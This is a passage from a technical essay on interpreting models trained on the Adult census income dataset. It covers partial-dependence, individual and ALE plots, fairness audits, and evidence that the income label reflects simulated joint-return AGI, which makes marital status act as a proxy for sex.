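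Hooker and Mentch used artificial data to show how models behave where there are no training records. Two attributes had a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome depended only on the first. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 200 such records. Where there were records, the forests' predictions depended very little on the second attribute, as they should. In the empty corners, where one attribute is high and the other low, the predictions changed with both. This is because each tree divides the data into compartments and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each one. A compartment that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some records, and these may lie at either end of the data. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data had a different problem, which was that their predictions differed more from one network to another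 farther from the records.

The same thing can happen with marriage. A decision tree that splits on relationship first gains little by splitting husbands again by marital status, since they are all married. If it doesn't, changing a husband to Never-married does not change his score. Another tree may split on marital status first, so the same edit puts him in the branch with single people and lowers his score. The two trees can give every real person the same score and still produce different plots.

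An accurate model can still produce misleading partial-dependence plots when attributes are closely related. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, trained a small neural network on each of 50 artificial datasets with two such attributes. The networks explained about 97% of the variation in the outcome, nearly the most that the noise allowed, but many of their partial-dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful. More data may not help enough either. When Hooker and Mentch increased the training records from 100 to 5,000, the distortion in their importance scores disappeared for weakly correlated attributes but only shrank for strongly correlated ones.

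They add that counterfactual explanations may have the same problem, though they did not test this. The problem would affect any hand edit that changes a husband's marital status but leaves the relationship column unchanged.

### Effects that the average hides

A plot can also be flat because two groups respond in opposite directions. About two thirds of the people in the Adult dataset are men. If marriage raised every man's score by 0.15 and lowered every woman's by 0.30, the average effect would be about zero. The What-If Tool can sort its plots by how much the score varies, which helps find influential attributes, but in the global view it would put the marriage plot at the bottom.

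Individual curves reveal such differences. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced them for this purpose. In one example, the researchers took 156 patients from a clinical trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, and trained a model to predict each patient's depression score after 15 weeks. The partial-dependence plot for treatment was flat, as if the choice made no difference, but the individual curves crossed. Switching treatment changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, almost 20% of the range observed in the trial. When the researchers coloured the curves by marital status, they found that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

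Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also draw centred curves. They choose a base value and subtract each person's score at that value from that person's whole curve. With Never-married as the base, every curve starts at zero, and its height at Married-civ-spouse is the change in that person's score when Never-married is replaced with Married-civ-spouse. Colouring the curves by sex would then show whether this change differs between men and women.

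Some of the spread may come only from the scale. Subtracting about 1.2 from the logit lowers a score of 0.65 to 0.35 but a score of 0.95 only to 0.85, because the logistic function flattens out near 0 and 1. Individual curves from a plain logistic model therefore change by different amounts even though marriage has the same weight for everyone. Plotting logits instead of scores removes this effect, and any remaining differences in the size of the change come from the model treating people differently.

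A difference between the curves may also be noise that a flexible model picked up. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues propose a test that works like a police line-up. They build 19 artificial datasets in which the attribute has the same effect on everybody, retrain the model on each and draw the curves. A viewer then looks for the real plot among the 20. Someone guessing would find it one time in 20. The real plot was easy to spot in the depression trial but much harder in a second case, about the acidity of white wine, so the evidence of a real difference was weaker there.

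Individual curves do not solve the problem of impossible records. Only one point on each curve comes from a real record, and the rest is extrapolation to some degree. Goldstein and colleagues mark the real point with a dot, which at least shows the reader how far the curve extends from that record's observed value. On a plot of marital status for husbands, all the dots would be at the married values.

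### Accumulated local effects

Apley designed another kind of plot, accumulated local effects (ALE), to avoid most of the extrapolation. Instead of giving everybody every value, it moves each person only a short way from their own. For age, the steps are:

1. Divide the age range into intervals that hold roughly equal numbers of people.
2. Score each person twice, once at the upper end of their own interval and once at the lower end, with everything else unchanged, and take the difference.
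3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the youngest interval onwards, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

Before the shift, the height of the curve at age *x* is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in N_k}\bigl[f(z_k,x_{i,\text{rest}})-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

where interval *k* runs from *z* with subscript *k*−1 to *z* with subscript *k* and contains the *n* people in the set *N*, and *k*(*x*) is the interval that contains *x*. A 43-year-old widow might be scored at 42 and 44, whereas a partial-dependence plot would also score her at 17 and at 90. Because step 2 compares each person with a slightly altered copy of the same person, differences between people in other attributes cancel out.

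The method is also fast. It needs two model runs per person, however many intervals there are, while a partial-dependence plot needs one run per person for every point on the curve.

Apley demonstrated ALE plots on the Adult data, using a boosted-tree model (a sum of many small decision trees) trained on the 30,162 complete records in the training portion. The model's score rose with age until about 50, then fell. It also rose with education, most steeply at the bachelor's, master's and doctoral or professional levels, and with weekly hours up to about 50. The ALE plots were nearly identical to the partial-dependence plots, but each took about nine seconds to compute instead of nine minutes. On this dataset, ordinary partial-dependence plots therefore seem safe enough for age, education and hours. Apley did not plot marital status, which is tied much more closely to another column.

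ALE would not help much there. It needs an order for the values, and categories usually have none, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) points out. Someone would have to decide whether Divorced comes next to Widowed or next to Never-married, and the curve would depend on that choice. The step between two marital statuses is also not a short one. Moving a husband from Married-civ-spouse to the next value makes him an unmarried or separated husband, which is the kind of record ALE is supposed to avoid. *TWICE* (2026), a study that predicts wages in Portugal, adds ALE plots to its partial-dependence plots only for three continuous attributes.

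Capital gains cause a different problem because 90% of the values are zero. About 450 of every 500 equally filled intervals would begin and end at zero, and the whole curve would depend on the few people who had any gain. *NObSP* (2026), which presents a rival way to separate the effects of attributes in neural networks, lists further weaknesses of ALE, including numerical errors that build up as the differences are added up. An ALE plot is still an average, so opposite effects among men and women can cancel out in it too.

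An investigator can check how well a set of curves describes a particular model. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, shift each attribute's curve so that its mean is zero, add the curves' values for a new person to the model's average score, and compare the total with the model's actual score for that person. They prove that when the attributes are independent, no sum of single-attribute curves matches the model better than the partial-dependence curves do. Giving each curve its own weight can't improve the match in that case, so if fitted weights clearly improve it on new people, the attributes depend on one another.

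Selbæk and Hammer tried this on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. Partial dependence did slightly better than SHAP, which divides each prediction among the attributes, when the attributes were independent, but SHAP did better on the real datasets with dependent attributes.

### Changing linked attributes together

For marital status, the practical remedy is to change both linked columns together, as in the hand test for one person, but for everyone in the dataset. The investigator makes two versions of each person's record. The married version sets marital status to Married-civ-spouse and relationship to Husband for men or Wife for women. The unmarried version sets them to Never-married and Not-in-family. The investigator scores both versions with the model and averages the differences separately for men and women. In the invented example, this gives 0.65 for the married versions and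 0.14 for the unmarried ones, which is the full difference of 0.50, allowing for rounding.

This no longer shows which of the two columns the model uses, but someone who wants to know how the model treats marriage rarely needs that. It is harder to choose a relationship value for unmarried people. A never-married 20-year-old may well be listed as Own-child, but a never-married 50-year-old probably isn't. The investigator could run the comparison with several values, or give each person the relationship value of a randomly chosen never-married person of the same sex and similar age. Hooker and Mentch recommend this kind of conditional sampling for measuring an attribute's importance. It also makes sense to leave out people for whom one version would be implausible, such as a 17-year-old husband.

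A two-attribute plot has one cell for each combination of values (42 for marital status and relationship), and each cell shows the average score when everyone is given that combination. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, advises against ordinary partial-dependence plots when attributes are highly correlated. It recommends two-attribute plots, individual curves or separate plots for subgroups to check whether attributes interact. On Adult, the investigator should count the real records in each cell and ignore any cell that has none. Apley's plot of age against working hours similarly uses black rectangles to cover combinations that nobody in the data had.

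For numeric attributes, *Automated Dependence Plots* (2019) extends the idea to directions in which several attributes change at once, such as age and education rising together. The method also searches for the directions in which the model behaves most unexpectedly, so users don't have to guess which plots to draw. The paper lists bias detection among the method's uses.

Another check is to retrain the model without certain attributes. If an investigator removes only marital status from the training data, the new model can recover most of the information from the relationship column, and its accuracy may hardly change. The investigator cannot work out the joint importance of two attributes from their separate scores. Hooker and Mentch consider removing or shuffling pairs of attributes together, and then retraining, the most reliable test they know for this situation.

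### Partial-dependence plots in fairness audits

Research on fairness audits has mostly found reasons for caution. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, consider an outside auditor who can only feed records into a model and read its predictions. If a company leaves the sex column out of the model, the auditor cannot plot a curve for sex, although marital status and relationship may still carry information about it. Averages can also hide interactions, and the records may be a biased selection.

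Their simulation combines several of these problems. It has 2,000 invented job seekers, and 63% of one gender apply for a job, compared with 23% of the other. Experience raises an applicant's chance of an interview. Age raises it for one gender and lowers it for the other, which is direct discrimination. A model given only experience has no curve for age or gender, and its experience curve is based only on applicants, who don't represent all job seekers. The opposite effects of age appear only when the model includes all three attributes and each gender is plotted separately.

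The Adult dataset also has a selection problem, because it includes only people with some income and some working hours. It leaves out husbands and wives who stayed at home without an income, so plots drawn from it cannot show how a model would treat them.

A model's owner can make partial-dependence plots conceal discrimination, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) showed in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, so a neutral-looking plot does not prove that the model is neutral.

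*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) changes what the plot measures, replacing the average score with the result of a statistical test for unfairness. The investigator sets one attribute to the same value for everyone and repeats the test. If the result changes from unfair to fair, that attribute may be a source of the unfairness. On Adult, one could set everyone to Never-married and Not-in-family, a combination possible for both sexes, and see whether the gap between the predictions for men and women closes. Changing marital status alone would be a poor test, because the relationship values "Husband" and "Wife" would still reveal a person's sex.

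*FALE* (2024) adapts ALE plots for auditing subgroups but leaves a comparison with partial-dependence plots to future work. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) plots the average difference between a model's decisions for two groups at each value of an attribute such as age. This shows at which values the model treats the groups differently, although people who share a value may differ in many other ways.

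Loftus, Hansen and Bynum, in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fairness*, propose an alternative called the causal dependence plot. It lets a change in one attribute carry through to the attributes it affects, but it requires some knowledge of cause and effect. Gideon and John (2026), in their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, warn that a system can pass every audit based on explanations and still be deeply unfair. They expect stronger guarantees from auditors who can inspect the training data and the model's internals, though even these auditors need assumptions about cause and effect that the data cannot supply.

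## Tracing the marital status effect back to the census records

Probing a model can show that it scores married people higher, but an investigator has to look at the records to find out why, starting with the labels. YData lists how many people in Adult's training portion have each marital status and relationship. Counting the labels in the same file gives the share above $50,000.

| Attribute | Value | People | Share above $50,000 |
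|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Married-civ-spouse | 14,976 | 44.7% |
| | Married-AF-spouse | 23 | 43.5% |
| | Divorced | 4,443 | 10.4% |
| | Widowed | 993 | 8.6% |
| | Married-spouse-absent | 418 | 8.1% |
| | Separated | 1,025 | 6.4% |
| | Never-married | 10,683 | 4.6% |
| Relationship | Wife | 1,568 | 47.5% |
| | Husband | 13,193 | 44.9% |
| | Not-in-family | 8,305 | 10.3% |
| | Unmarried | 3,446 | 6.3% |
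| | Other-relative | 981 | 3.8% |
| | Own-child | 5,068 | 1.3% |

People who live with a civilian spouse are labeled high-income almost ten times as often as people who never married. Age explains part of this, since never-married people tend to be younger. Two other patterns are harder to explain by earnings. Wives are labeled high-income slightly more often than husbands, although women in the 1990s earned much less than men. The data also contains more than eight husbands for every wife, although the survey covers whole households and should include both spouses when they live together.

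### Where the label came from

UCI's page for Adult does not state which survey field became the label. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996) lists four conditions for including a record: age above 16, adjusted gross income (AGI) above $100, survey weight above 1 and weekly working hours above 0. AGI is the only income measure among them.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for a later dataset, *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), is more explicit. According to the page, the label comes from "total person income" rather than AGI, so it may behave differently from the original Adult label. Ding and colleagues note that Ron Kohavi co-created both datasets, so this remark probably reflects first-hand knowledge.

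According to IPUMS CPS, which supplies the survey's records to researchers, the AGI figures come from a Census Bureau model that simulates tax returns, not from respondents' answers. *New Methods for Simulating CPS Taxes* (O'Hara, 2004) describes how the Bureau replaced this model in 2004 and how the old version, from the early 1980s, worked. The model sorts people into filing units, which are groups of people who would share a tax return. The old version calculated AGI by adding estimated capital gains to the income people reported. For a couple filing jointly, AGI would therefore include both spouses' earnings.

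It also matters whose record carries that figure. IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, the entry for the AGI field in the 1992 to 2010 surveys, notes that the "value is from tax filing unit head", the person the model assumes files the return.

### The missing wives

The IPUMS note leaves open whether the couple's AGI appears only on the head's record or the Census Bureau copied it onto both spouses' records. If the Bureau had copied it, nearly every working wife would meet Adult's AGI condition, and the dataset would contain most of the survey's working wives. But the training portion has only 1,568 wives, compared with 13,193 husbands, a gap of roughly 11,600.

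Adult's condition on working hours removes wives without a job, but this can't explain the whole gap. If it did, only about one wife in eight would have had paid work, but more than half of married American women did. The AGI condition explains the rest if wives' records usually had an AGI of zero.

The wives who remain would then be those the tax model treated as heads, perhaps because the survey listed them first in their household. Their records would carry the couple's combined income, which would explain why they have the high-income label as often as husbands do. No source states this, but it fits the documentation and the counts.

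People listed as Married-spouse-absent fit the same explanation. They are married, yet their share of high-income labels is close to that of widowed people. In the model O'Hara describes, people file jointly if they are married or if their spouse is away in the armed forces, and everyone else files alone. This rule would treat only the two marital statuses with high shares as joint filers. The evidence is limited, because only 418 people have an absent spouse and they may differ from other married people in many ways. The rule also comes from the 2004 model, although O'Hara reports that both models produced a very similar mix of return types.

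A filing unit is usually smaller than a household, although researchers often call the suspected quantity household income. An adult daughter who lives with her parents and earns a salary would normally file her own return. This matches the data, since only 1.3% of people listed as Own-child have the high-income label. If the label were based on the whole household's income, many sons and daughters of well-paid parents would have it too.

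### How a joint return changes the label

In a hypothetical example, a husband earns $35,000, his wife earns $20,000, and neither has other income. The tax model treats them as joint filers, with him as the head.

| Record | Own income | AGI on the record | Result in Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Him, married | $35,000 | $55,000 | included, labelled above $50,000 |
| Her, married | $20,000 | $0 | left out |
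| Him, unmarried | $35,000 | $35,000 | included, labelled below |
| Her, unmarried | $20,000 | $20,000 | included, labelled below |

With no change in earnings, a couple would contribute one record with a high-income label if married, but two records with low-income labels if single. The husband's occupation, education and hours all fit a salary of $35,000, so a model trained on many such couples can best account for his high-income label by using his marital status. This would be correct, since marriage does predict the label, but it is a mistake to treat the label as a measure of what he earns.

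The label is wrong about the head's own income only when the head earns $50,000 or less and the spouse's income brings the total above $50,000. If the head earned $60,000, the label would be correct with or without the spouse's income. If the couple earned $20,000 and $15,000, the label would also be correct, because their total is below the threshold.

Many couples were probably in that position. O'Hara gives median AGIs from the old tax model for the 2002 tax year of $58,085 for joint returns and $19,030 for single people. Only the joint median is above $50,000. Prices and wages were lower in 1993, and single filers differ from couples in age and occupation, so these medians don't show how much of the gap comes from adding two incomes.

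### A rough test from published totals

A direct test would compare each person's Adult label with their own income in the 1994 survey. Neither UCI nor Ding and colleagues report such a comparison, but published totals allow a rough one.

The KDD data combine the 1994 and 1995 surveys. They contain 299,285 records, which is about as many people as two complete surveys would cover. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, March/April 1994 Match File* puts a normal month at about 112,000 people aged 15 or over and 33,000 children, plus an extra 2,500 Hispanic households every March. The calculation then goes as follows:

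1. Le Quy and colleagues count 13,691 men with an income above $50,000 in the KDD data, or 10.03% of the men.
2. Their percentages imply that they counted about 95% of the records. Scaling up for the rest gives about 14,400 men, or 7,200 per survey.
3. Adult comes from only one of these surveys and leaves out many of the people in it, so it should contain no more than about 7,200 such men.
4. About 30% of Adult's 32,650 men have the high-income label, which is about 9,800.

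Assuming the two survey years were similar, at least 2,600 of the men with a high-income label, more than a quarter, therefore seem to have had personal incomes of $50,000 or less. Some of the difference could come from the estimated capital gains, which count towards AGI but which the survey did not cover. The rest would have to come from a spouse's income.

Wives provide a second comparison. Among married high earners in the KDD data, men outnumber women five to one. The survey covers about as many wives as husbands, so a wife was about a fifth as likely as a husband to have a high income of her own. In Adult, wives are slightly more likely than husbands to have the high-income label. All of Adult's wives worked, so the gap should be smaller there, but it would be surprising if that alone had removed it.

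Anyone with access to the survey could run the direct test:

1. Obtain the March 1994 records with AGI, total personal income, relationship and tax filing status.
2. Apply Adult's four conditions.
3. Create one label from AGI and another from total personal income, both with a threshold of $50,000.
4. Check which label reproduces Adult's share of high incomes among husbands and among wives.
5. Count the married people whose AGI is above the threshold but whose own income is not.

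The last count would give the number of labels that depend on something other than the person's own income. Removing the capital gains from AGI and counting again would separate the effect of a spouse's income from the effect of the estimated gains.

### The case for individual income

Many descriptions of Adult treat the label as a person's own income. UCI describes the task as predicting whether the "annual income of an individual" exceeds $50,000, and Fabris and colleagues also describe the target as the respondent's income. Even IPUMS CPS defines AGI in general terms as an individual's taxable income less certain items. The note on the KDD page deserves more weight than these brief descriptions of a task or tax concept because it identifies the field behind the label and explicitly distinguishes that field from total personal income.

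Ding and colleagues also write about individual income when they place $50,000 at the 76th percentile overall and the 89th among women. But these percentiles match the labels in Adult, where about 24% of people and 11% of women are above the threshold. They therefore appear to describe the dataset's income variable, and would be the same whether it measured one person's income or a couple's.

Their reconstruction of the dataset provides better evidence. They started from the 1994 survey, which has more than 400 candidate variables, and looked for the sources of Adult's 15 columns. They accepted a variable only if every Adult record had a counterpart in the survey that matched on that variable and on all those they had already accepted. They matched 13 columns this way and found a near match for native country, but none for the survey weight. The income label must therefore be among the 13,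 but they don't name the survey variable they used for it when they describe the matching.

The size of the reconstruction suggests that Adult's $100 income condition used AGI. The reconstruction, which followed Adult's conditions as far as possible, has 49,531 records, only 689 more than Adult. Requiring more than $100 of a person's own income instead would have admitted thousands of working wives and made the total much higher. The researchers attribute the small surplus to the weight condition, which they could not apply.

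The evidence therefore suggests that the label is based on AGI, and that for most married people it is based on the couple's combined AGI. The KDD page directly supports the first claim. The second is an inference from the IPUMS note, the missing wives and the totals, and the direct test could still disprove it.

### How the label distorts comparisons of men and women

In *Bias in OLAP Queries*, Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018) came across the problem while looking for sex discrimination. Their program, HypDB, checks database queries that compare the averages of two groups. In Adult, 30% of men and 11% of women have the high-income label, and earlier fairness papers had taken this as evidence of discrimination.

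HypDB looks for other attributes that differ between the two groups and could explain the gap. It then compares men and women who have the same values for those attributes. With *Y* equal to 1 for a high-income label and *z* standing for a combination of values, the adjusted difference is

$$\sum_z \bigl(E[Y\mid \text{man},z]-E[Y\mid \text{woman},z]\bigr)\Pr(z)$$

Each combination counts in proportion to how common it is. After this adjustment, the shares were 25% for men and 23% for women, which reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to two. HypDB also scores each attribute's responsibility for the original gap. Marital status scored 0.58, compared with 0.13 for education, 0.07 for capital gains, and 0.04 each for working hours and age.

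Salimi and colleagues looked more closely at marital status because of its high score. They noticed that the data contain more married men than married women, and that marriage is associated with high income. They concluded that the label reports AGI, which "could be household income", and that researchers should not use Adult to investigate gender discrimination. They wrongly describe AGI as coming from people's tax forms, but the Census Bureau simulated it.

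Their adjusted figures are not evidence that women were paid almost as much as men. If the label measures a couple's income, comparing husbands with wives only compares one set of couples with another. In the invented couple, the wife earns $15,000 less than the husband, but whichever of them is the head has an AGI of $55,000. The labels would show no gap between husbands and wives even if every wife earned far less than her husband.

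Researchers can still use the Adult dataset to test whether a particular model relies on marital status, since that depends only on the model. The dataset is poor evidence on whether married people earned more, and it cannot establish whether employers paid women less than comparable men.

Adult's labels don't record anyone's opinion of married people or a decision by an employer or lender, and a tax calculation could have produced much of the difference between married and unmarried people. Researchers who don't know where the labels came from may look for a social explanation instead. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022) groups Adult's marital statuses into married and unmarried, reports a clear bias towards married people, and suggests that people at the time may have considered them more stable and a "safer bet". It then resamples the data to balance the two groups.

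### Capital gains that nobody reported

The tax model also explains some odd results involving capital gains. IPUMS CPS lists capital gains and losses among the fields that come from the model. According to O'Hara, the old model took average gains from tax statistics that were a year out of date and assigned them to filing units at random, with the amount depending on the unit's AGI class.

Adult's capital-gain column shows clear traces of this. Real investors would nearly all have different gains, but the 2,712 people with a gain in the training portion have only 118 different amounts. $15,024 appears 347 times, $7,688 appears 284 times and $7,298 appears 246 times. Another 159 people have $99,999, which is probably the largest number the field could hold.

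Each amount therefore partly encodes an income class, so a model can use it to infer something about AGI and thus the label. The gain is also part of AGI, so a large enough gain could by itself have moved someone above $50,000. These two data artefacts make the column a better predictor than a person's real capital gains would be.

The neural network's capital-gain curve may dip at about $3,000 because the tax model gave gains of that size mainly to filing units with lower incomes. If so, the network correctly treated those gains as a sign of a low-income label. An investigator can check by listing the labels for each of the 118 amounts. If the amounts work as codes, many of them should appear almost entirely with high-income labels or almost entirely with low-income ones.

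Generated counterfactuals can rely on the same code. Samoilescu and colleagues' method often raised capital gains to between $7,000 and $10,000, a range that contains several of the common amounts in the data. These increases may reflect a feature of the Census Bureau's calculation that has little to do with how investments affect a person's income.

O'Hara criticized the old method for assigning too few gains to people with low incomes and excessive gains to some people with high incomes. For 2002, it gave a capital gain to 12.3% of filing units, compared with 8.3% in the tax authority's statistics. The new model copies gains from similar tax returns, which makes the amounts more varied, but they are still estimates. O'Hara's *Tax Variable Imputation in the Current Population Survey* lists both gains and losses among the estimated inputs to AGI.

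A model trained on Adult could therefore make wrong predictions for real applicants. If an applicant really made $3,000 from selling shares, the model would apply a pattern it learned from averages assigned at random.

### The survey weight

The fnlwgt column is the survey's final weight, the number of people in the US population that the record represents. It is easy to mistake for a fact about the person, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) warns that people may read it as a wage because it contains the largest numbers in the file.

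The raw numbers are too large to be head counts, however. YData reports an average of 189,778 and a total of 6.18 billion for the training portion alone, more than twenty times the US population. The file probably omits a decimal point before the last two digits. Dividing by 100 gives about 1,900 people per record and 62 million in total, which is plausible.

The weight is useful for estimating population figures and should not be an input to a model, as the KDD page also advises. On Adult, weighting makes little difference to the overall share of people above $50,000. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* finds that this share is 24.1% in the training portion without the weights and 23.9% with them. The correlation between weight and label is −0.01.

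A partial-dependence plot for the weight is therefore a useful check on the model. The curve should be nearly flat. If it has steps or peaks, the model has probably learned noise, which is easy to do with a column of 21,648 distinct values.

A more troubling cause of a curve that isn't flat could also be that the weight carries information about Hispanic origin, for which Adult has no separate column. The Census Bureau adjusts the weights to match independent population estimates, according to the description reproduced in Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*. Since 1984, according to the Bureau's documentation, these have included estimates of the Hispanic population, so the weight may partly reflect Hispanic origin. Removing the weight before training avoids both problems.

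### Dates and missing answers

Adult combines facts from two years. According to the Census Bureau's documentation, income and employment in the March 1994 survey refer to the preceding year, while demographic facts such as marital status refer to the time of the survey. Two people who married in January 1994 would therefore be recorded as married, but with their incomes from 1993, when both were single. If the tax model used their marital status in March, it would also have combined those incomes. Few couples would have married between the start of 1994 and the survey, so this mismatch can explain only a small part of the marital status effect.

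The Census Bureau also filled in some of the incomes. When people didn't answer an income question, it used the answer of someone with similar demographic and economic characteristics, a procedure known as hot-deck imputation. If marital status was one of the characteristics used to find a match, a married person who didn't answer would have been given another married person's income. This would strengthen any existing link between marriage and income within the categories used for matching. Adult has no column that marks filled-in answers, so an investigator would have to go back to the survey to exclude them.

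### Where the $50,000 threshold falls

The threshold can change the result of an inspection even if every income is correct. Ding and colleagues had recovered the income amounts behind the labels, so they could create new prediction tasks by moving the threshold. They tried values from about $6,000 to $70,000, trained a boosted-tree model for each, and measured its accuracy and two kinds of unfairness, violations of demographic parity and violations of equal opportunity. Equal opportunity requires that a model correctly identify the same share of the high earners in each group.

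They also tested three ways of making the predictions fairer: changing the data before training, changing the training itself and adjusting the predictions afterwards. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

- Near $25,000, making the predictions fairer cost much more accuracy than it did near $50,000.
- With the method that changes the training to achieve demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose.
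- At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the measurements of equal opportunity became imprecise.

A repair that reduces accuracy only slightly on Adult could therefore reduce it much more on the same people with a different income threshold. The logistic regression classified 91.4% of Black people correctly, but as with women, this is mostly because so few of them earn more than the threshold.

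The threshold also affects how much a second salary matters. Two people who earn $26,000 each are both well below $50,000, but their joint return is above it. Most full-time workers would exceed a $10,000 threshold even without a spouse's salary, so a joint return would change fewer labels. Repeating the marital status test on models trained with several thresholds would show whether the effect is particularly strong near $50,000. This comparison can't separate the effect of a couple's combined income from that of a real difference in earnings, because both effects can vary with the threshold. Separating them would require a label based on each person's own income, such as the one in ACSIncome, the replacement dataset that Ding and colleagues built.

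## Judging whether marital status stands in for sex

An investigator might test whether a model treats men and women differently by changing only the sex column and rerunning the model. If no prediction changes, that column has little or no influence, but the model may still treat men and women differently because other columns can carry the same information. A model trained without the sex column would always pass this test, since there would be nothing to change.

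In the Adult dataset, the relationship column is the most obvious substitute for sex. Its values "Husband" and "Wife" imply a person's sex, and they cover 45% of the people in the training portion (14,761 of 32,561). Marital status doesn't name a sex, but its values are spread very unevenly between men and women, since 61% of the men are husbands and only 15% of the women are wives.

One measure of how well an attribute predicts sex is the balanced error rate, which Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020) describe in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*. The investigator guesses everyone's sex from the attribute, then averages the share of wrong guesses among men and the share among women. A rate of 50% means that the attribute carries no information about sex. Guessing "man" for everyone who lives with a spouse and "woman" for everyone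 else is wrong for 39% of the men and 15% of the women, so the balanced error rate is 27%. Guessing "man" only for people listed as husbands in the relationship column lowers the rate to 20%.

Ordinary accuracy would not show this. Guessing sex from marital status is right for 69% of people, but guessing "man" every time is right for 67%, because most of the records belong to men.

A proxy also has to affect the predictions, so if the model ignored marital status, the difference of 46 percentage points between the shares of men and women living with a spouse would have no effect. If living with a spouse raised everyone's score by 0.30, that difference would raise men's average score by about 0.14 more than women's.

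### Which attribute carries the gap

Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the credit-card company Discover, measured this effect on Adult. They removed sex, race, age, native country and the survey weight, and also relationship because of its overlap with sex. They then trained a boosted-tree model on the seven remaining attributes and compared the scores of men and women using the Wasserstein distance:

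$$\mathrm{Bias}=\int_0^1\bigl|F_{\text{men}}^{-1}(p)-F_{\text{women}}^{-1}(p)\bigr|\,dp$$

Here *F*⁻¹(*p*) is the score at rank *p* within a group, so *p* = 0.5 gives the median. The formula compares the median man's score with the median woman's, does the same at every other rank, and averages the differences. It requires no threshold, which suits lenders who use the scores directly.

The distance was 0.19. Women scored higher at almost no ranks, so this is practically the difference between men's and women's average scores. It matches the 19-point gap in the labels, so a model with neither the sex column nor the relationship column reproduced practically the whole gap.

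To trace the gap to single attributes, they calculated the partial dependence at each person's own value of an attribute, averaging over 4,000 records. They then measured the distance between the results for men and for women. It was about 0.12 for marital status, far more than for any other attribute. These contributions need not add up to the total gap of 0.19, so the 0.12 can't be read as a share of it. Dividing 0.12 by the 46-point difference between men's and women's marriage rates suggests that living with a spouse raised the score by roughly 0.26. The problem of unmarried husbands doesn't arise here because the model had no relationship column.

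They then retrained the model without marital status. The distance fell to about 0.10, so roughly half the gap remained. That half must have come through the other six attributes, such as occupation and working hours. On test data, the chance that the model ranked a random high-income person above a random low-income one fell from 0.918 to 0.855. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that removing an attribute may not reduce bias if others can stand in for it, as the relationship column could have done here.

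They also compared men and women within each marital-status group. The distance was negligible among people who had never married but substantial among married and previously married people. The result for married people is odd, because husbands and wives in Adult have the high-income label about equally often. The model had no column that separates wives from husbands, so it probably treated a wife's shorter hours or different occupation as it would a husband's and underestimated how often wives have the label.

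### Rewriting records for the other sex

Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority*, studied the link from the other direction by asking which attributes change when a program rewrites a man's record to look like a woman's, or the reverse.

They trained two neural networks against each other. A generator rewrote each record as if the person were of the other sex, while a discriminator tried to tell rewritten records from real ones and to identify the person's sex. Training also required that rewriting a record and then reversing the change should recover the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. Neither network was trained to predict income.

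The largest changes were in relationship and marital status. Husbands recorded as Married-civ-spouse typically became unmarried people or wives. Occupation changed only slightly. In a statistical test, the real and rewritten records differed in marital status, relationship and occupation, but not in work class, education, race or nationality. Working hours and capital gains also changed somewhat.

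These rewritten records show how men and women differ in the dataset, but not whether an income model uses those differences. To find out, the investigator has to run the model on both versions of each person's record. Sharmanska and colleagues did this with a logistic regression, and the two predictions matched for 93% of the test records. They had trained the model on both original and rewritten records, which tends to reduce its reliance on the differences, so the predictions would probably match less often for a model trained only on the originals.

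### Paths from sex to income

Ghai and Mueller (2022) present D-BIAS, a program that draws a causal graph of a dataset, where an arrow means one attribute affects another. Users can correct the graph, delete arrows they consider unfair, and generate new data from the edited graph.

In their own case study, Ghai and Mueller took 3,000 random records from the Adult dataset. An algorithm tested which attributes remained related after accounting for others, then proposed arrows from cause to effect. It left seven links without a direction, so Ghai and Mueller chose those directions using their knowledge. It also drew an arrow from marital status to gender, which they reversed because people have a sex before they marry.

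The corrected graph had four paths from gender to income, none of them direct. Two started with an arrow from gender to marital status, one with an arrow to work class, and one with an arrow to working hours. Ghai and Mueller deleted these three arrows and generated new data. The difference between the shares of men and women earning above $50,000 fell from 19 percentage points to six.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem because the sample was small, the equations were linear, and the authors chose several of the directions themselves. A user study with ten other people tested whether they could use the program, not whether the graph was correct.

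The arrow from gender to marital status is especially doubtful. Ghai and Mueller noticed that most men in their sample were married and most women were single, which they attributed to sampling bias. The shortage of wives in Adult supports this explanation. Adult's selection is similar to that of a club that admits husbands and single people but no wives. All the club's married members would be men, even if sex had no effect on who married.

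All three studies used Adult, so they share this problem. Their models could use marital status as a proxy for sex because the pattern is in the training data, but the proxy could be much weaker among real applicants. An investigator should calculate the shares of married men and women in the population where the model will be used before assuming the effect carries over.

### Causal counterfactuals and counterfactual fairness

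A causal counterfactual describes what the rest of a woman's record would have been if she had been a man. Working this out requires a causal graph. A small one has four variables: sex, marital status, weekly hours and income. Arrows run from sex to marital status and hours, and from marital status and hours to income. Another arrow runs directly from sex to income, to allow for an employer who pays women less for the same work. To test a model, the analyst replaces income with the model's prediction.

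Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this into a definition. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible prediction *y*,

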